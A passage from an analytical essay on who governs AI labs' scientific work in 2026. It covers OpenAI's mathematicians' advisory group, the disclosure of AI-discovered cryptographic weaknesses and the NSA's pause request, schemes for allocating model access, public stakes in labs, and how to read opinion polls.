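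His argument for having the first conversation is convincing, but it is less clear that it justifies staying on indefinitely. If OpenAI keeps adopting the easy recommendations and citing the group's name, the group may do more to raise OpenAI's credibility than to change its behaviour. Publishing its advice is the group's main protection, because anyone can compare the advice with what a lab then does. The members can also leave, and nine resignations would embarrass OpenAI more than their refusal to join would have.

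A boycott would have little direct effect on the labs' income. One reader of Woit's post argued that OpenAI and Anthropic would barely notice even if every academic stopped using AI. Another thought the labs were more exposed because they sell tools to companies that also have ideas to protect. A drug company might hesitate to do its research with a lab with a reputation for racing its own customers. The Navier–Stokes dispute could give OpenAI that reputation whether or not it had used anyone's data.

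Mathematicians also have some bargaining power. OpenAI's offer to pay for workshops suggests that it wants people to understand its results, and for now it needs mathematicians for that. They could agree to study a lab's proofs only if the lab met the group's standards. Such an agreement would be hard to maintain, because a young mathematician who could make a career by explaining one of the 372 solutions would be giving up a great deal by refusing, and somebody else would soon explain it instead. Mathematicians' bargaining power also weakens as models get better at explaining their own work.

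### How much influence the group has

AGMAI's influence varies a good deal among the five decisions that a lab makes about its research capability.

| Decision | AGMAI's level of influence on OpenAI | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| How fast to develop the capability | None | The pace of internal progress is outside its remit |
| Which problems to work on | Consulted | It asked for an end to tests on internal models, and OpenAI carried on |
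| What to publish, when and how | Consulted, with some effect | OpenAI adopted parts of the advice and postponed others |
| Who may use the model | Consulted | The group commented on access, and OpenAI said only that it was working on a release |
| What to withhold as dangerous | None so far | The group's public advice is about how to release results |

On the choice of problems, the group comes close to the third level, a reasoned answer. OpenAI gave a public reason for continuing its tests, but it was not obliged to, and it did not mention the request it was turning down. If OpenAI firmly committed to replying to each recommendation in writing, the group would move up a level. This would take OpenAI almost no effort and would make it much easier to draw up the table of which recommendations the company followed.

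The last decision is awkward for the group because its first principle, that labs should responsibly release significant results as soon as possible, has no exception as worded for a theorem that would help an attacker. A group of nine mathematicians could probably recognise such a theorem in number theory, but deciding whom to warn about it would take knowledge that none of them was chosen for.

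The members aim to represent the interests of the mathematical community as well as they can, but Hairer admits that they are not a representative sample. All nine hold posts at well-known institutions in Europe or the United States. None is a student or early-career mathematician, although the Leiden drafters had warned that AI would often hurt those groups most. OpenAI chose whom to approach first, and those people helped choose the rest, without a vote by mathematicians.

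The International Mathematical Union would have a better claim than the group to speak for the profession, since it represents mathematicians from all countries. But it might have taken months to agree on anything, and OpenAI was about to publish. Tillmann, who was a vice-president of the union when she endorsed the Leiden Declaration, links the group to the union, but this does not authorize the group to speak on the union's behalf. The 600 replies let other mathematicians contribute to recommendations that would otherwise have relied on the judgment of nine people.

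In a statement that WAM quotes, OpenAI described AGMAI as a bridge to the "broader public" as well as to mathematicians. That overstates its connection to the public. AGMAI gives OpenAI expert input, but it has no lay members, it addressed its consultation to mathematicians, and its stated purpose is to work for the best interest of mathematics. Mathematicians and the public often want the same things, such as proofs that people can check, but their interests may diverge when money is at stake. Taxpayers, whom nobody consulted, might prefer OpenAI to use its computing on malaria rather than graph theory, or to spend its workshop budget on teaching.

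## Who decided what to do with the cryptographic weaknesses found in 2026

Labs' models produced several results about cryptography in 2026, and the labs handled them differently. In July, Anthropic published an attack on a new scheme that was not yet in use. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in cryptography that people already rely on, but did not name the affected algorithms.

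### An attack that Anthropic could publish

HAWK was a scheme for digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message or software update comes from its supposed sender. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the US government's encryption standards, was considering HAWK as one of several "post-quantum" schemes, meant to resist the quantum computers that may one day break today's cryptography. On 28 July Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK that the company's researchers had found with Mythos, the model it had held back that spring. The model's work took about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*.

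ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken* reports that the attack cut the estimated effort needed to crack HAWK's smallest version by a factor of about 67 million. The designers could have made the keys much larger or changed the construction, but HAWK would then have been too big or too slow to compete. They withdrew HAWK the next day.

Publishing was an easy decision because nobody's data depended on HAWK, and the flaw would have done far more harm if it had emerged after banks and governments adopted the scheme. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University whom Willison quotes, thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is still choosing its new ones. The attack is also easy to check. As Green explained in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), on the blog Cryptography Engineering, it runs in a few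 hours against a weakened version of HAWK, so a lab can share the code and let anyone test whether it recovers the keys.

### Who learned of the December findings, and when

In their joint statement of 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public. The companies withheld their methods, the exact dates of discovery and the names of the algorithms. They decided what to disclose, and when, in "close consultation" with the US government.

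| Who | What they learned | When |
|---|---|---|
| The US government | The weaknesses | Before rumours spread in late November; the exact date is secret |
| Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites | Enough for its chief executive to call it "a big deal" | By 2 December |
| The public | AI discoveries affect some cryptography now in use | 2 December |
| Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | Enough to call the discovery "valid" | By 3 December |
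| The public | OpenAI and Anthropic made the discoveries | 5 December |

The public first heard from three US agencies, including the NSA, which called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", according to LBC's *UK public transport network 'at risk'*. CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* reported that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, confirmed the next day that the discovery was new and concerned algorithms in use. He added that about 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection and that people did not need to worry about their bank accounts.

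The NCSC has provided the best outside confirmation so far, but it is only partly independent. The agency belongs to GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, and got its information from the US, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

People who must act on the warning have received mixed signals. The NCSC kept its existing timetable, under which organisations should upgrade their most important systems by 2031 and everything else by 2035. Its technology chief thought this "sufficient" but promised to keep it under review. OpenAI and Anthropic brought their own upgrades forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. A hospital's computer manager can't tell whether the labs are being cautious or know something that makes 2031 too late. Politicians have the same difficulty. LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister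 insists* reports that Britain's Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, called the 2031 date "too long". Without details of the weaknesses, neither she nor the minister defending the government could show who was right.

American legislators were not much better placed. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that on 30 November two members of the House, James Walkinshaw and Bennie Thompson, asked a committee chairman to arrange a classified briefing with the labs and several agencies. By then the NSA knew about the research and had already asked the labs to change it.

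### Two weeks of outside review

On the day of the legislators' request, Anthropic published four papers about lattices, the many-dimensional grids of points on which two of the new post-quantum standards depend. The companies describe the December weaknesses as unrelated. Anthropic had found a method that would in theory let a quantum computer attack some lattice problems faster than before, but only with keys far larger than anyone uses.

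Anthropic had shared the work with outside cryptographers on 16 November, according to Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It*. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new body of 21 researchers, published its assessment alongside the papers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* reports that the group found the attack "falls far short" of compromising the standards.

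The outline of the secret had leaked by then. *Nature* reported a rumour on 26 November that AI had cracked internet encryption, and alarm grew when an Anthropic engineer posted a link to the review group's website. Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* quotes Elliot Glazer, who blamed the panic on Anthropic and the others who had kept the papers secret, and called this "shameful". Knodel's *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (2026) blames the commentators for not waiting a few days for an expert assessment.

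Glazer's complaint looks fair in hindsight, since the papers put nobody at risk. But Anthropic needed outsiders to confirm that before it published, and two weeks is not long. If labs went quiet only when they had found something dangerous, attackers could infer the danger from the silence. A short, routine delay for every cryptography result would prevent this and give people less reason to assume that a delay means disaster.

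### The request to pause

Before the rumours, the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to small teams in close contact with the agency. The New York Times reported the request on 3 December. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* adds, citing the Financial Times, that the request followed a different discovery from the one in the lattice papers.

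On 6 December, Axios added that the two labs and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA they were making faster progress than expected. They had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Freedom Bunker's *It’s About Keeping It From You* (2026) includes these passages from Axios. A Turkish report of the same story, *NSA'nın yapay zeka şirketlerinden şifrelemede geçici durdurma istediği belirtildi*, says it is not known which companies complied.

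The NSA has not publicly explained the request. Axios reported that intelligence officials feared China could steal the work and use it. That is a serious reason for the request, because a method can't be stolen before someone has worked it out.

The labs say they test models' cryptographic skills to learn what they can do before release, and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time. They have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models, including internal ones, from helping to develop new attacks. Their statement doesn't reveal whether they paused testing. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) took it as a sign that testing continues, because of a sentence saying that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, but the companies were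 summarising somebody else's argument there.

Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who has won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, published *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) that week. She argues for careful disclosure but against slowing research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs.

Whether Goldwasser is right depends on how soon others would find the same weaknesses. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third could, and public models have recently trailed internal ones by months. Replacing the old algorithms will take years. US agencies have until the end of 2030 or 2031 to convert their most important systems, and until 2035 for the rest. The danger would therefore probably last long after a pause by American labs ended.

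However, the case for continuing is weaker for research into attacks on the old algorithms. Defenders already know they must replace those algorithms, so further attacks would mainly show how soon they must do it. Research into attacks on the new standards is much more useful, because the world is about to depend on those standards. A pause limited to the old algorithms would have met much of the NSA's concern with little harm to defenders. The published accounts don't make clear whether the agency asked for such a narrow pause.

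The NSA's history as a codebreaker makes it hard to take its advice on trust. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that it had pushed a flawed random number generator into a NIST standard, which NIST dropped the following year. In 2015 the House voted 383–43 for an amendment by Thomas Massie, a Republican from Kentucky, to stop NIST from spending money on consulting the NSA or the CIA about altering cryptographic standards, but the final bill left it out. The House vote is about as close as American voters have come, through their representatives, to deciding whether a spy agency should help shape their encryption.

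Massie now expects AI to uncover more hidden flaws of this kind. But the labs describe the December weaknesses as mathematical, which counts against the explanation that someone planted them. The NSA has also told the operators of sensitive government networks to hurry, which it probably wouldn't do if it wanted everyone to stay vulnerable. But it could still exploit the weaknesses abroad while American systems moved to safety.

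Axios also reported that the NSA vets unreleased models far more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, "like a secret regulatory regime". In August, Defense One (2026) had already reported that the agency was taking a central role in the government's evaluation of advanced models. If Axios is right, the state has more power over internal models than any published rule gives it, and voters can't judge how well it uses that power.

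### Why the usual way of disclosing flaws doesn't fit

Security researchers usually practise coordinated disclosure, which means telling the people who can fix a flaw before telling the public. Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate* gives an example from October, when an AI scan found a bug that could crash Bitcoin's main software. The developers confirmed the bug and released a fix before the public heard about it. Researchers often set a deadline so that a company can't delay indefinitely. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, normally allows 90 days.

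A scheme like HAWK suits this practice because it has a known team of designers, who in this case could withdraw it within a day. Nobody owns a widely used algorithm in the same way, and if its mathematics is weak, the only full remedy is to replace it. Whitehouse compared replacing it to preparing for the year 2000, and asked people to imagine touching "every piece of software that communicates over the internet".

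Nearly everyone with a phone is affected, so the finder can't warn them all privately, and somebody has to choose who hears first. Cloudflare heard first, which is sensible because it can protect many websites at once, but the choice favours its customers over people whose hospital runs its own old server.

Even a vague warning reveals useful information. Someone who hears that a program has a bug still has to find it, and may give up. But if a rival lab learns that a well-known mathematical problem is easier than it looked, it has reason to fund the search, just as a rumour was enough to start OpenAI working on Navier–Stokes.

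### Accountability while the details stay secret

The public would have its best chance to contribute if rules were agreed in advance, because people can discuss rules without knowing any secrets. The rules could cover whether a spy agency or a civilian one is told first, whether allied governments are told the same day, when and for how long officials may ask a lab to stop, and who hears an appeal. Such rules are plausible, since the US government has had published rules since 2017 for deciding whether its agencies reveal software flaws or keep them for spying. In this case, the request to pause would have had an end date and a stated legal basis, if it had one. Outsiders could also have checked whether the labs and the agency followed the rules, though the rules would not have settled how dangerous the weaknesses are.

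Independent reviewers can check a claim about security only if they see the evidence. The academics behind the 1980 review scheme lacked the security clearances to see it. Independent reviewers with clearances could have told the public whether "no immediate threat" was a fair description of the December findings. So far, that assurance comes from the companies that found the weaknesses and from governments that want to avoid a panic.

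The Cryptography Incident Review Group is an obvious candidate to review such weaknesses, but its published assessment covers only the lattice papers. Free Press Journal's *Not An Anthropic Group* reports that the group's website does not explain how it chooses cases, how it will publish its findings or whether it has any formal authority. The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026) notes that some members also work for cryptocurrency firms, which have money at stake in any announcement. Checking can also take time, as when Anthropic's researchers needed nearly a month to become confident of another attack, on a weakened version of a common cipher, that Claude had developed in a week. A security clearance could make matters worse if it stopped reviewers from publicly disagreeing with the government.

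A deadline for publication is harder to design. Ninety days would give attackers the method years before most organisations had replaced the old algorithms, while 2035 is too far away to be much of a deadline. Even then, spies could use the published method to read encrypted messages they had copied years earlier, which no upgrade can protect. A better rule might set one date for naming the algorithms and a much later one for publishing the method, with secrecy lapsing unless an independent panel renewed it. The companies have given no dates. Under such a rule, hospitals would at least know when they would learn which systems to replace first.

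Some information could come out sooner. The review group asked labs to report which systems had resisted attack and how much effort the labs had spent on each. This would help people choose replacements, but so few algorithms are in wide use that a complete list of those that resisted would reveal which ones had failed. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed part of this information by stating that the post-quantum standards were unaffected. Eurasia Review proposes short, dated statements that separate what experts know, what must stay confidential and what people need to do. Such a statement on 2 December could have told ordinary users whether they needed to do anything beyond keeping their devices up to date.

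Publishing the reasons afterwards would have changed nothing in December, but people behave more carefully if they know that others will read the record. Nobody should be able to rewrite that record, and cryptography offers a way to prevent it. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a document, and any change to the document changes the code. A lab could publish the hash of its dated log now and the log itself years later, and anyone could check that the two matched. The lab would need to add random characters to the log before hashing it. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who said he had been briefed on the lattice work, posted a hash of one paper's title without adding them, and by the next morning someone had worked out the title.

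A log like this would show when each lab found the weaknesses, whether it reported them "promptly", as claimed in the joint statement, and whether it paused when the NSA asked. It could not prove that the lab had recorded everything, or show whether an intelligence agency had used the weaknesses in the meantime. Only the government could disclose that. While it stays classified, the public depends on legislators with access to secrets, such as those Walkinshaw and Thompson wanted to brief, to ask about it.

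## Who gets to use the models: allocation, public research facilities and ownership

At a meeting of leading mathematicians on AI at the Royal Society in London in October 2026, Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, strongly objected to private companies owning fundamental knowledge. He asked why they should decide who gets access to the most powerful models, and on what basis. He accepted that intellectual property deserves protection and that a method for breaking encryption may have to stay secret. Infobae's *Matemáticos temen que OpenAI y Anthropic controlen quién accede a los hallazgos* (2026) took his remarks from The Observer. More than 300 people attended and 700 joined online, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Μαθηματικά και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), but they issued no joint statement and set no date for talks with the companies.

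Part of Bridson's worry was that in the long run companies would keep knowledge behind paywalls, and people would have to pay for a chatbot to understand new research. A milder version of this had happened three days before the meeting, when OpenAI announced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind much of particle physics, but kept its 1,147 pages private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with them. The committee wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Checking first is reasonable, but it gave five people access to the proof before everyone else. Terence Tao told The Observer about a similar problem at Anthropic, which pays mathematicians to write up its models' solutions and so chooses who writes the paper.

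In *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*, Tao (2026) quotes a report by Britain's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences that lists access to AI among the field's priorities.

Owners normally choose their customers, so a lab can easily explain why it gets to decide who uses its model. Its criteria for choosing are harder to explain, because it has never had to publish them.

### How a telescope or a collider chooses its users

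Bridson's model was the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, where a research board takes advice from scientific committees and decides who may run experiments. The procedure is easier to follow at a telescope, because each team needs only a small share of the time. The Hubble Space Telescope works roughly like this:

1. Each year the institute that runs the telescope publishes a call for proposals, with a deadline, the time available and the rules. Astronomers in any country may apply.
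2. A team explains what it wants to observe, why it matters and how much time it needs.
3. Panels of outside astronomers rank the proposals without seeing the applicants' names. Panel members with a conflict of interest sit out.
4. The institute's director approves the list, which ends where the time runs out.
5. Losing teams get comments and can apply again the next year, but they usually can't appeal against the panel's scientific judgment.
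6. Winning teams usually have the data to themselves for some months. After that, anyone can download the data from a public archive.

The institute began hiding applicants' names in 2018. In the first round without names, proposals led by women did slightly better than those led by men, for the first time on record. One round is weak evidence, but it suggests that small procedural details can affect who gets to use a scarce tool.

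CERN's experiments can involve thousands of people and last for decades, so the review takes longer. A team submits a letter of intent and then a full proposal, a committee of physicists questions it, and the research board decides. Member governments set the budget through a council on which each has two delegates. CERN's founding convention requires it to make its results generally available and to stay out of military work.

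The public takes no part in choosing experiments at either place. Governments fund the work and scientists make the choice, much as at the National Science Foundation. CERN's answer to Bridson's question is therefore expert input. Applicants do get a reasoned decision, under published rules, from people who gain nothing by turning them down.

The comparison is also weaker because a telescope can look at only one patch of sky at a time, while a model can serve millions of people at once. Labs therefore don't need a committee to ration everyday use. They do have to ration very large computing jobs, and they choose to limit early access to new models.

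### What researchers can apply for

The closest equivalent to telescope time in AI-assisted mathematics is a fund that the Simons Foundation, a New York charity, announced on 15 October. NDTV's *Simons Foundation, Anthropic, OpenAI Commit Rs 142 Crore To Help Mathematicians* (2026) reports a total of $15 million. OpenAI and Anthropic committed $5 million each, which leaves $5 million to come from the foundation. Anthropic's share includes computing and access to Claude as well as money. OpenAI's share is meant to help mathematicians understand results produced by AI, including OpenAI's own.

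The foundation, not the companies, awards the money, partly through an open call. This follows advice from AGMAI, the group of nine mathematicians who advise OpenAI, that existing nonprofits should choose which projects to support. The foundation's president, David Spergel, said that mathematicians should lead the discussion of how to use the tools, "not any single company or institution".

The fund's way of choosing projects is fairly close to the telescope's, but the companies still decide how much to give, which models to offer and in which countries. Ana Caraiani, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told the Royal Society meeting that no institution in Romania, where she was born, could apply to use the models, and that most countries were in the same position. Neither company's announcement mentioned the internal models that mathematicians had complained about. Martin Hairer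 did not think open models, which anyone can download, were a substitute, because they can't compete with the best models. He called it an enormous problem that two American companies would control one of the main tools of research.

Access through the labs' own programmes works less like access to a telescope. OpenAI offered Timothy Gowers free use of its models, and no panel compared him with other candidates. Anthropic invites applications for four-month fellowships in science and in subjects such as philosophy and law, which pay between $100,000 and $167,000. Fellows must already have the right to work in the United States. Their main task is to build tests and datasets that show where Claude reasons badly. An earlier group's work now informs Claude's training, according to Business Today's *Anthropic opens applications for 2027 STEM & conceptual reasoning fellowships*. The fellowship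 is a well-paid job improving the company's product, so scientists with their own research plans would need a different programme.

Public and charitable schemes mostly share out computers and money.

| Scheme | Who can apply | Who chooses | What the winners get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubble Space Telescope | Astronomers in any country | Outside astronomers, then the director | Observing time and a period of exclusive use of the data |
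| Simons fund with OpenAI and Anthropic | Mathematicians, but not in every country | Simons Foundation | Money for workshops and similar events, some access to models and computing |
| Anthropic's fellowships | Researchers with the right to work in the US | Anthropic | A salary for improving Claude |
| Empire AI call | Researchers in a New York consortium | Simons Foundation | Support for two-year projects on shared computers |
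| INCITE, run by the US Department of Energy | Researchers in any country, including at companies | Outside reviewers, then the computing centres | Time on the largest US government supercomputers |
| AI for Math Fund | Teams around the world | A philanthropic fund | Grants of up to $1 million to build tools for mathematics |

The Simons Foundation has put $75 million into Empire AI, according to its *Funding Opportunity Available for Empire AI Projects* (2026). That is five times the size of the fund it runs with the labs. The call, *Utilizing the Full Power of Empire AI*, offers awards for six to 12 projects in mathematics and four other sciences. The AI for Math Fund requires winners to make all their code, data and results open, according to Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Math Fund*. In its first round it chose 29 of 280 submissions, about one in ten, according to the Human Computation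 Institute, one of the winners. The success rate was that low even after the donor, a trading firm, had doubled the money to $18 million.

None of this computing comes with a leading model, so researchers can use it only to train or run weaker ones.

The American government's largest effort is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. He ordered the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in one system and to list at least 20 scientific challenges. The department then signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Officials choose the mission's main targets, whereas any astronomer can propose a target for a telescope. This gives elected politicians more influence over the aims of research than CERN's members have over its experiments. The quality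 of those aims will depend on whom the officials ask. *Some Notes on AI*, a blog post on mathematics and physics, says that one of them, "Unifying Physics from Quarks to the Cosmos", does not look at all promising.

### What $15 million would buy

OpenAI says it spent millions of dollars on computing for the Millennium Prize problems, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. An outside estimate put the Navier–Stokes run alone at more than $10 million. If the Simons Foundation spent its entire fund on computing, it could afford one run at that price. The remainder, less than $5 million, would not cover a second run, and there would be no money for workshops, the fund's main purpose.

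Most problems are far cheaper to attempt. Tasmin notes in *Mathematicians need to act* that new results in combinatorics cost roughly $2,000 at OpenAI's customer prices. At $2,000 an attempt, the fund could pay for 7,500 attempts. If one in eleven succeeded, as in OpenAI's October release, mathematicians would get full or partial solutions to nearly 700 problems. That is probably optimistic, because OpenAI used an internal model and the fund's users might have access only to a public one.

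A $2,000 request and a $10 million run call for different rules. If six professors spent an hour discussing the $2,000 request, their time could cost almost as much as the request. It would be simpler to give every active researcher an allowance and let them choose their own problems, as Polanyi would have wanted. The $10 million run uses money that could give 5,000 mathematicians $2,000 each, so it needs a panel, published criteria and a good explanation for the people who go without.

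The fund is also small relative to the companies' resources. Anthropic's $5 million is about $1 for every $16,000 it raised on the stock market a month later. Some of that $5 million is in access to Claude, which costs Anthropic less to provide than a university would pay for it.

### When the owner competes with its users

Telescope managers have little reason to want an applicant's idea for themselves, but AI labs may have more, since some of their staff do research in the same fields as their customers.

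In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system that resembles CRISPR. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. The New York Times reported that Anthropic had said it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them.

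If both of Anthropic's statements are true, the Copenhagen team's conversations were not the source. Two groups that search similar data for similar things can easily find the same thing. But the team can't check the statements, and the arrangement is uncomfortable even if everyone behaved perfectly, because a scientist who wants useful help has to describe an unpublished idea to a product whose owner employs biologists and has far more computing power. Tristan Buckmaster was in much the same position before the Navier–Stokes announcement, since he had used OpenAI's models in his own work. Scientists who worry about this will avoid using the best tools on their best ideas, which would hurt research even if no lab ever read their conversations.

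Amazon has a similar conflict, because it sells its own goods on the site where other merchants sell theirs. In 2022 it promised the European Commission that it would not use those merchants' private data in its own retail business, and a trustee monitors whether it keeps the promise. A lab could accept the same arrangement, with an auditor inspecting the records of who opened which conversations and what data went into training. The auditor could confirm or refute Anthropic's two statements without publishing anyone's biology research. A lab could also copy the telescope's period of exclusive use. A customer would register an unpublished problem with an independent body, and the lab would agree not to work on it for some months. Customers could abuse this by registering every famous problem, so the body would need to ask for evidence of progress.

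A tougher rule would require labs to serve their competitors on equal terms. In 1912 the US Supreme Court made the companies that controlled the railway crossings over the Mississippi at St Louis open them to other railways on reasonable terms. American courts have since become reluctant to order this kind of sharing, partly because companies may not build things they will have to share. The precedent also fits internal models, which nobody sells, better than public ones, because a mathematician who distrusts OpenAI can buy from Anthropic or Google. But requiring labs to share their internal models would be close to the idea that labs should use only released models, and would have the same problem with dangerous ones such as Mythos.

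### A CERN for AI

Dimitris Koukoulopoulos, a mathematician at the Université de Montréal, would rather have the public build its own facility. In *A CERN for AI-assisted science?* (2026), written nine days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, he compares passive scientists to England's footballers, who lost a World Cup semifinal in stoppage time after falling back to defend their lead. He argues for public funding of the most advanced AI infrastructure for academic research, and cites Canada's commitment to national computing and the EU's planned "gigafactories" (large AI computing centres).

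His proposal would let academics use advanced AI, and they or whoever ran the facility would choose which problems to work on. It would not give anyone control over OpenAI or Anthropic, which could go on as before, and it would not directly earn the public any money.

People mean different things by a "CERN for AI". RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) distinguishes five concepts and finds no consistent opinion about the form, function or purpose of such a body. It proposes comparing them with a business strategy tool that examines an organisation's competitors, new entrants, substitutes, suppliers and customers. In these respects, a public AI facility would differ greatly from CERN. No company sells time on a better collider than CERN's, but a public AI facility would have to compete with the labs for chips and staff, and its users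 could switch to a commercial model at any time.

Two European proposals would benefit different users because they have different purposes. The European Commission's chief scientific advisers want a European Distributed Institute for AI in Science, which would give academics more computing power and data. Critics told Science Business that the plan was too narrow, spread the institute across too many places and lacked a concrete budget. The think tank CFG wants a European facility that would build leading models of its own, support start-ups and strengthen defence against threats such as cyberattacks. A mathematician in Bucharest would gain more from the advisers' plan than from CFG's, which would do more for companies and defence ministries.

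The European Commission says it is already delivering a CERN for AI, but the Science Business opinion article *The European Commission is playing with words* disagrees. It credits CERN's success to the 12 countries that founded it in 1954 and gave it autonomy, a long life and trust in its scientists. A research programme that must win its budget again every few years lacks that security.

Money is a harder problem, because a public facility would have to keep paying for new models just to keep up. The Large Hadron Collider started up in 2008 and is still the world's most powerful collider, but a leading AI model can fall behind within months. In September 2025, Swiss universities released Apertus, a language model built on a smaller budget. They published its weights, training data and methods, so anyone can use it without asking permission. This fully answers Bridson's question about who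 decides for Apertus, but it is much weaker than the models he was asking about.

A cheaper option would be for governments to buy access to commercial models in bulk and have a research council allocate it the way observatories allocate telescope time. Scientists would get better tools sooner and a fair procedure for large requests. A big enough customer could also insist on terms that a single university can't get, such as access for poorer countries, audits of who reads users' conversations, and the same model that the lab's own mathematicians use. The lab could still refuse, raise the price or withdraw a model, so scientists would be able to use the models but wouldn't have much control over them.

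A public facility would also have to be less open than CERN. A rule that all results must become available suits particle physics, but it would be reckless for a working attack on encryption or the design of a virus. Deciding what to hold back would be as difficult for a public body as it is for a lab. But a public facility could do work that labs neglect. Jon Keating, an Oxford mathematician who helped to organise the Royal Society meeting, wonders whether mathematics will come to resemble particle physics, with hundreds of researchers working together to understand a result. A group that size could benefit from a permanent facility.

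### Shares in the companies

The government could instead own part of the labs. By June 2026, senior Trump administration officials had reportedly discussed taking stakes in major AI companies, and Sam Altman had raised the idea of OpenAI voluntarily giving the government shares, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Altman proposed a more ambitious plan in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, in which large companies would pay a yearly tax of 2.5% of their market value, in shares, into a fund that would pay every adult American.

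Such a fund would spread the profits, but it would not give scientists access to the models. Any public control would depend on the terms of the shares it held. When the US government took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, it got no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. Two months earlier, by contrast, it had accepted a single "golden share" in US Steel that lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters, but carries no claim on the profits.

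| Proposal | Money for the public? | Use of the models? | Control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koukoulopoulos's academic facility | No, it costs money | Yes, for academics | Over the facility, not over the labs |
| CFG's European facility | Only through economic growth | Yes, for researchers and companies | Over its own models |
| An open public model such as Apertus | No | Yes, for anyone, but it is weaker | Over how it is trained, not over how people use it |
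| Buying access in bulk | No, it costs money | Yes, for researchers | Only what the contract includes |
| Shares given by OpenAI | Yes | No | Only if the shares carry votes and the government uses them |
| Altman's fund of company shares | Yes, for adult Americans | No | Depends on who votes the shares |
| A golden share in a lab | No | No | Yes, over the decisions it lists |

A golden share could be a suitable way for the government to control how fast a lab develops more capable models. Its terms might require the lab to get the government's consent before training a model above a certain capability, which no current law requires. But one person, the president, would hold this power and might use it to help friends or punish critics, so legislators would have reason to insist on published criteria and a right of appeal.

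Owning ordinary shares could make a government worse at deciding whether a new model is safe. If it owned a tenth of OpenAI, it would gain when the company grew faster, and so would every voter who received a cheque from the fund. The officials judging the model would know that a delay could cut those payments.

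## What surveys show about whom people want to decide

Surveys can measure legitimacy in the descriptive sense of acceptance. In 2026 pollsters repeatedly asked Americans whether they trusted AI companies and the government, how fast AI should develop and who should check it. In the polls discussed here, they did not ask who should decide which scientific problems a lab's models work on, what the lab publishes or which scientists may use the models. The results are therefore most informative about the pace of development.

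### What a margin of error covers

If a pollster picks people at random, the margin of error at 95% confidence is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *n* is the number of people who answer and *p* is the share who choose a given option. For 1,000 people who split evenly, this is 3.1 percentage points. If the pollster repeated that survey many times, about 95% of the results would fall within 3.1 points of the true figure. Halving the margin takes four times as many people.

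In May, Fox News (2026) asked 1,002 voters whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI or act independently. Coordination led by 51% to 49%, which is too close to show which side had a majority among voters overall.

Surveys are less precise than the standard margin-of-error formula suggests, because some groups respond less often and pollsters give those groups' answers extra weight. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a margin of error of 3.5 points for 1,320 people, compared with 2.7 points under the formula.

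The margin of error also doesn't cover the bias that arises when people choose whether to respond. California Insider, a news site, found that 88% of the readers who answered its survey thought AI was advancing faster than our ability to control it. Worried readers had more reason to answer, and nobody can calculate how much difference that made. The same problem affects the signature counts of the mathematicians' declarations and the replies to AGMAI's consultation. Large numbers don't solve it: in 1936 the *Literary Digest* collected more than two million postal ballots and predicted the wrong winner of the US presidential election.

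Online opt-in panels, whose members sign up to answer surveys, fall somewhere in between. Pollsters weight the answers to match the population and usually report a margin of error, but that margin is reliable only if the volunteers think like similar people who didn't volunteer.

### Trust in companies and governments

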